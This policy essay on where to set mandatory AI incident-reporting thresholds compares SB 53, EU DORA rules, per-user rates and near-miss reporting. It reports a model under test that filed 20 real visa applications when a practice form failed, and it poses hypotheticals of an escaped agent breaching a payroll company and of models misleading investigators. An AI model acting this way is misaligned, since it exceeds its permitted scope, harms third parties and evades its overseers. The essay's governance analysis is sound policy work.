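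AI law can copy DORA's approach only in part. A bank can count its own locked-out clients, but an AI developer often can't count the people its model has hurt, because they may have no dealings with it. An AI version of DORA would work best with numbers the developer can measure itself, such as how many outside systems an agent entered, how long it ran without monitoring, or how many users received a faulty version.

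### Dividing harm by the number of users

DORA's client test combines a percentage, 10%, with an absolute number, 100,000. Ten percent is 2,000 clients at a bank with 20,000 and three million at a bank with 30 million. With the percentage alone, the larger bank could lock out almost three million clients without having to report it. The absolute number prevents this because it is the lower threshold for any service with more than a million clients.

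A per-user threshold for AI would have the same flaw. Suppose a law required a report once a product had seriously injured more than one in every 100,000 users. A company with 500,000 users would have to report after the sixth injury, but a company with 500 million users would not have to report until the 5,001st. The largest provider could therefore injure the most people before it had to report, and that number would rise as it gained users.

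Dividing by population suits FEMA, which needs to judge whether a state can cope, but it doesn't suit injuries. A patient hospitalized after a chatbot misled her is no less injured because the chatbot has many other customers. The division would make sense in an AI law that released aid to a damaged town or region, but the divisor would be the population of that town or region, and such a law would have a different purpose from SB 53.

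Many of the people AI systems harm are not users. An escaped agent could break into a company where nobody has ever opened the chatbot, so it is unclear which total to divide by when calculating the share of people affected.

The one decent argument for a per-user threshold is that, under an absolute threshold, the more popular of two products that are equally safe per user will generate more reports and could look more dangerous. Publishing user numbers alongside the reports fixes this without changing the trigger. Rates per user also belong in periodic reports, because an aggregate analysis needs them to show whether a product is becoming more harmful.

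### Actual harm or near misses

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted real forms to the US government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to complete a practice version of a form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and used that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. None went any further, and the department said its systems had not been compromised.

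A law that applies only after someone is harmed would not cover this incident, because nobody was hurt. Yet the incident exposes a flaw that could matter elsewhere, since a model that uses a live system in place of a broken test could do the same with a bank or a power grid.

Public health has long used reporting triggers that don't require many victims. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues apply the same idea to three kinds of AI event: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; theft of model weights; and loss of control by the developer. They consider such a trigger justified when time to act is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Theft of model weights probably meets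 these conditions.

Their requirement that harm be likely is much stricter than the break-even model, in which a 1-in-10,000 chance is enough. The difference is reasonable because their criteria are for deciding when to call for international coordination, which costs far more than a report.

The objection to including near misses is that the term has no natural boundary. Nearly any malfunction could have caused harm in slightly different circumstances, and near misses are likely to far outnumber injuries. Gomez and colleagues reduce the number by counting a near miss only if harm was closely averted and the event revealed a failure that affects other systems or countries. The visa applications might meet the second condition, but it is debatable whether any harm was closely averted.

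DORA deals with this by letting firms choose whether to notify the authorities of a significant cyber threat. A firm judges significance partly by whether the threat would have met the criteria for a major incident if it had materialised. AI rules could combine mandatory and voluntary reporting in the same way. Wei and Heim, who examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, discuss mandatory thresholds alongside voluntary channels. Under voluntary reporting, though, the least careful companies are probably the least likely to report.

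### One level or several

A single threshold triggers a one-page notice and a costly investigation at the same level of severity. The break-even table suggests that the thresholds for these two duties should be far apart. Arnold and Llerena argue similarly, though without a break-even calculation, that light reports should be required for a wide range of incidents and that today's narrow categories should be kept for more demanding disclosures.

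The proposal also calls for different reporting speeds. A few severe incidents would need an immediate response, while periodic reports would be enough for many others. If a quick report would distract engineers from stopping the problem, the company could send a bare notice and explain later. That explanation would include much more than state laws now require, such as how the company detected the incident, whether it had seen earlier warnings, and when it plans to resume testing.

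Each extra level requires a company to classify every incident again and adds a boundary where it can slant the facts. Two levels are probably enough for a small office at first, with a short notice triggered by the kind of event and a full report triggered by harm or by a request from the office.

### Fixed or indexed, and who may change it

If prices rose by 51%, as they did while FEMA's indicator stayed the same, SB 53's $1 billion threshold would be worth about $660 million in today's money. That would widen the duty to report, which some people would welcome, but inflation is a poor way to decide how wide the duty should be. Adjusting the threshold for inflation each year would prevent this.

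The laws also depend on a computing threshold of 10^26 operations, which is harder to keep up to date than a dollar amount that can be adjusted for inflation. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold may become as capable as an older model above it. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), Matias and Zhang argue that such thresholds can't account for AI agents at all. They would judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it. As an example of what New York's law misses, they cite a University of Toronto demonstration that AI models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

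Either legislators or an agency therefore has to revise the law. An early draft of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In a later version, the Department of Technology could only advise the Legislature, according to another Assembly analysis. Arnold and Llerena favour a narrow rulemaking power. They point out that some events become less useful to report once people understand them, much as a drug reaction stops needing an urgent report once it is on the label.

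The argument for leaving changes to the threshold to the Legislature is that a reporting duty carries penalties, and companies can plan for a statute more easily than for an agency's changing views. An agency that can widen a duty can also narrow it under industry pressure. FEMA had the power to raise its indicator but left it at $1 for thirteen years. Because whoever has the power to change a threshold may not use it, requiring a review every year or two matters at least as much as who conducts it.

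Under DORA, legislators named the criteria for an incident's severity, such as the number of clients affected and the length of the outage. Financial supervisors then drafted the numerical thresholds after a public consultation, and the European Commission adopted them. A state could similarly name theft of model weights and loss of control in its statute and leave the numbers to an agency.

### The case for a narrow threshold

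There are good arguments for keeping thresholds high. Reports cost money, and SB 53's reporting duty applies to smaller frontier developers as well as large ones. Reporting harmless incidents also takes engineers' time away from fixing dangerous ones.

Too many reports could also defeat the purpose of reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services is mainly a disaster agency, and it has to find people who can tell an alarming agent log from a routine one. If it can't, additional reports will accomplish little. Arnold and Llerena, who want more reporting, concede that states often lack the resources and expertise to handle national security matters.

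Confidentiality is harder to settle. A useful report on an escaped agent may describe a security hole that others could exploit, so a large collection of reports would attract hackers. California keeps the reports from the public, and according to CalMatters (2025), even legislators and the governor may not receive details that companies call trade secrets. This secrecy protects companies but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a wider reporting duty would be worthwhile.

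The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to avoid telling companies how to build models, but a weaker reason to keep the reporting threshold high, since a lower threshold would also produce transparency.

Probably the strongest of these arguments is that a company that must report whatever it finds may prefer to find less. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty begins only when a company conducts a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or do them badly. Matias and Zhang think that New York's law already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards for documenting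 and minimising conflicts of interest. They also warn that models trained by trial and error have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this.

These arguments count against requiring long reports on everything. They count much less against a one-page notice that someone has stolen a model.

### The proposals of 2026

Most of the proposals came after the Hugging Face breach. On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI lab to ask California to change SB 53, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In *OpenAI Calls For California To Strengthen Its AI Safety Laws*, Chen (2026) quotes the company as wanting the law to "be amended to expand safeguards".

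OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. According to Constantin, it defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" is a real concession, because no injury would be necessary. But the definition closely fits the last incident, the Hugging Face breach, and would apparently leave out a theft of OpenAI's own weights or an agent that deceived OpenAI's engineers without touching anyone else's systems.

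GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, goes much further. It recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would also need an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data and carry out their plans to fix failures. To encourage candour, GovAI suggests piloting a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to companies that report promptly. The requirement to preserve data is at least as useful as the lower threshold, because an early notice helps little if the company deletes its logs before an investigator arrives.

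In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, Hoefer reports. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Whoever writes it will face the same choices as the states, because "incident" alone could mean anything from a failed test to a catastrophe.

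On 10 November the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to put laws like SB 53 into practice. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in bad policy, while late ones may leave people exposed. It recommends letting companies design their own safety practices, making them disclose the evidence, and giving the government the means to check it. The report treats the sorting of incident information as one of the early decisions that will shape California's system for years, and says the state will need to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers now works at the emergency office that receives the incident reports.

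Eight days later California published recommendations from a process that Governor Newsom had ordered in September. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced that the state should set baseline safety standards instead of the companies. It also called for independent testing, wider incident reporting, and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Its summary of the recommendations gives no new reporting threshold.

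The shutdown power would change the break-even calculation in two ways. Early reports would become more valuable, because a state that can stop a model can prevent more of the loss. But reporting would also become riskier for companies, because a report might lead the state to switch off their product. If California adopts the shutdown power, it will need something like GovAI's safe harbour more than it does now.

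Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Companies operating in several states would rather not meet a different rule in each, and OpenAI asks for harmonised transparency frameworks in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. If California adopted a new threshold, the three state laws would no longer be nearly uniform unless New York and Illinois followed.

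### Three invented incidents

The options are easier to compare using specific cases. Each case assumes that the rule applies to the developer, which has 100 million users.

An intruder copies the weights of a frontier model. The developer finds out the next day, and so far nobody has used the copy to hurt anyone.

In the break-in, an AI agent being tested reaches the internet, enters a payroll company's systems and copies the records of 150,000 people. The clean-up costs $3 million, and nobody is injured.

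In one example, a chatbot gives some users the wrong doses for a common medicine. Over five months, 60 people in six states go to hospital, and all of them recover.

| Rule | Theft | Break-in | Wrong doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws as enacted | No, until it leads to an injury | No, unless the agent's deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | No, because the cases are separate and involve none of the listed conduct |
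| List of health outcomes, as in drug safety | No | No | Yes, from the first hospital stay |
| List of dangerous events, with no harm needed | Yes | Yes, as a loss of control | No |
| Several numbers, adapted from DORA | Yes, because a malicious intrusion is enough | Yes, on the number of people and the cost | Probably, once the developer groups the cases, on duration and the number of states |
| More than one injury per 100,000 users | No | No | No, because the threshold is 1,000 injuries |
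| OpenAI's August definition | No, because the developer itself was the target | Yes | No |

A state could cover all three incidents by combining the list of dangerous events with the list of health outcomes. The DORA-style rule also covers them, but it would probably cover many minor incidents too, as it did in finance.

Every "yes" in the last column assumes that the developer knows about the patients, but it may not know about them. In the theft, the developer has all the information it needs on the first day, but the state laws allow it to wait.
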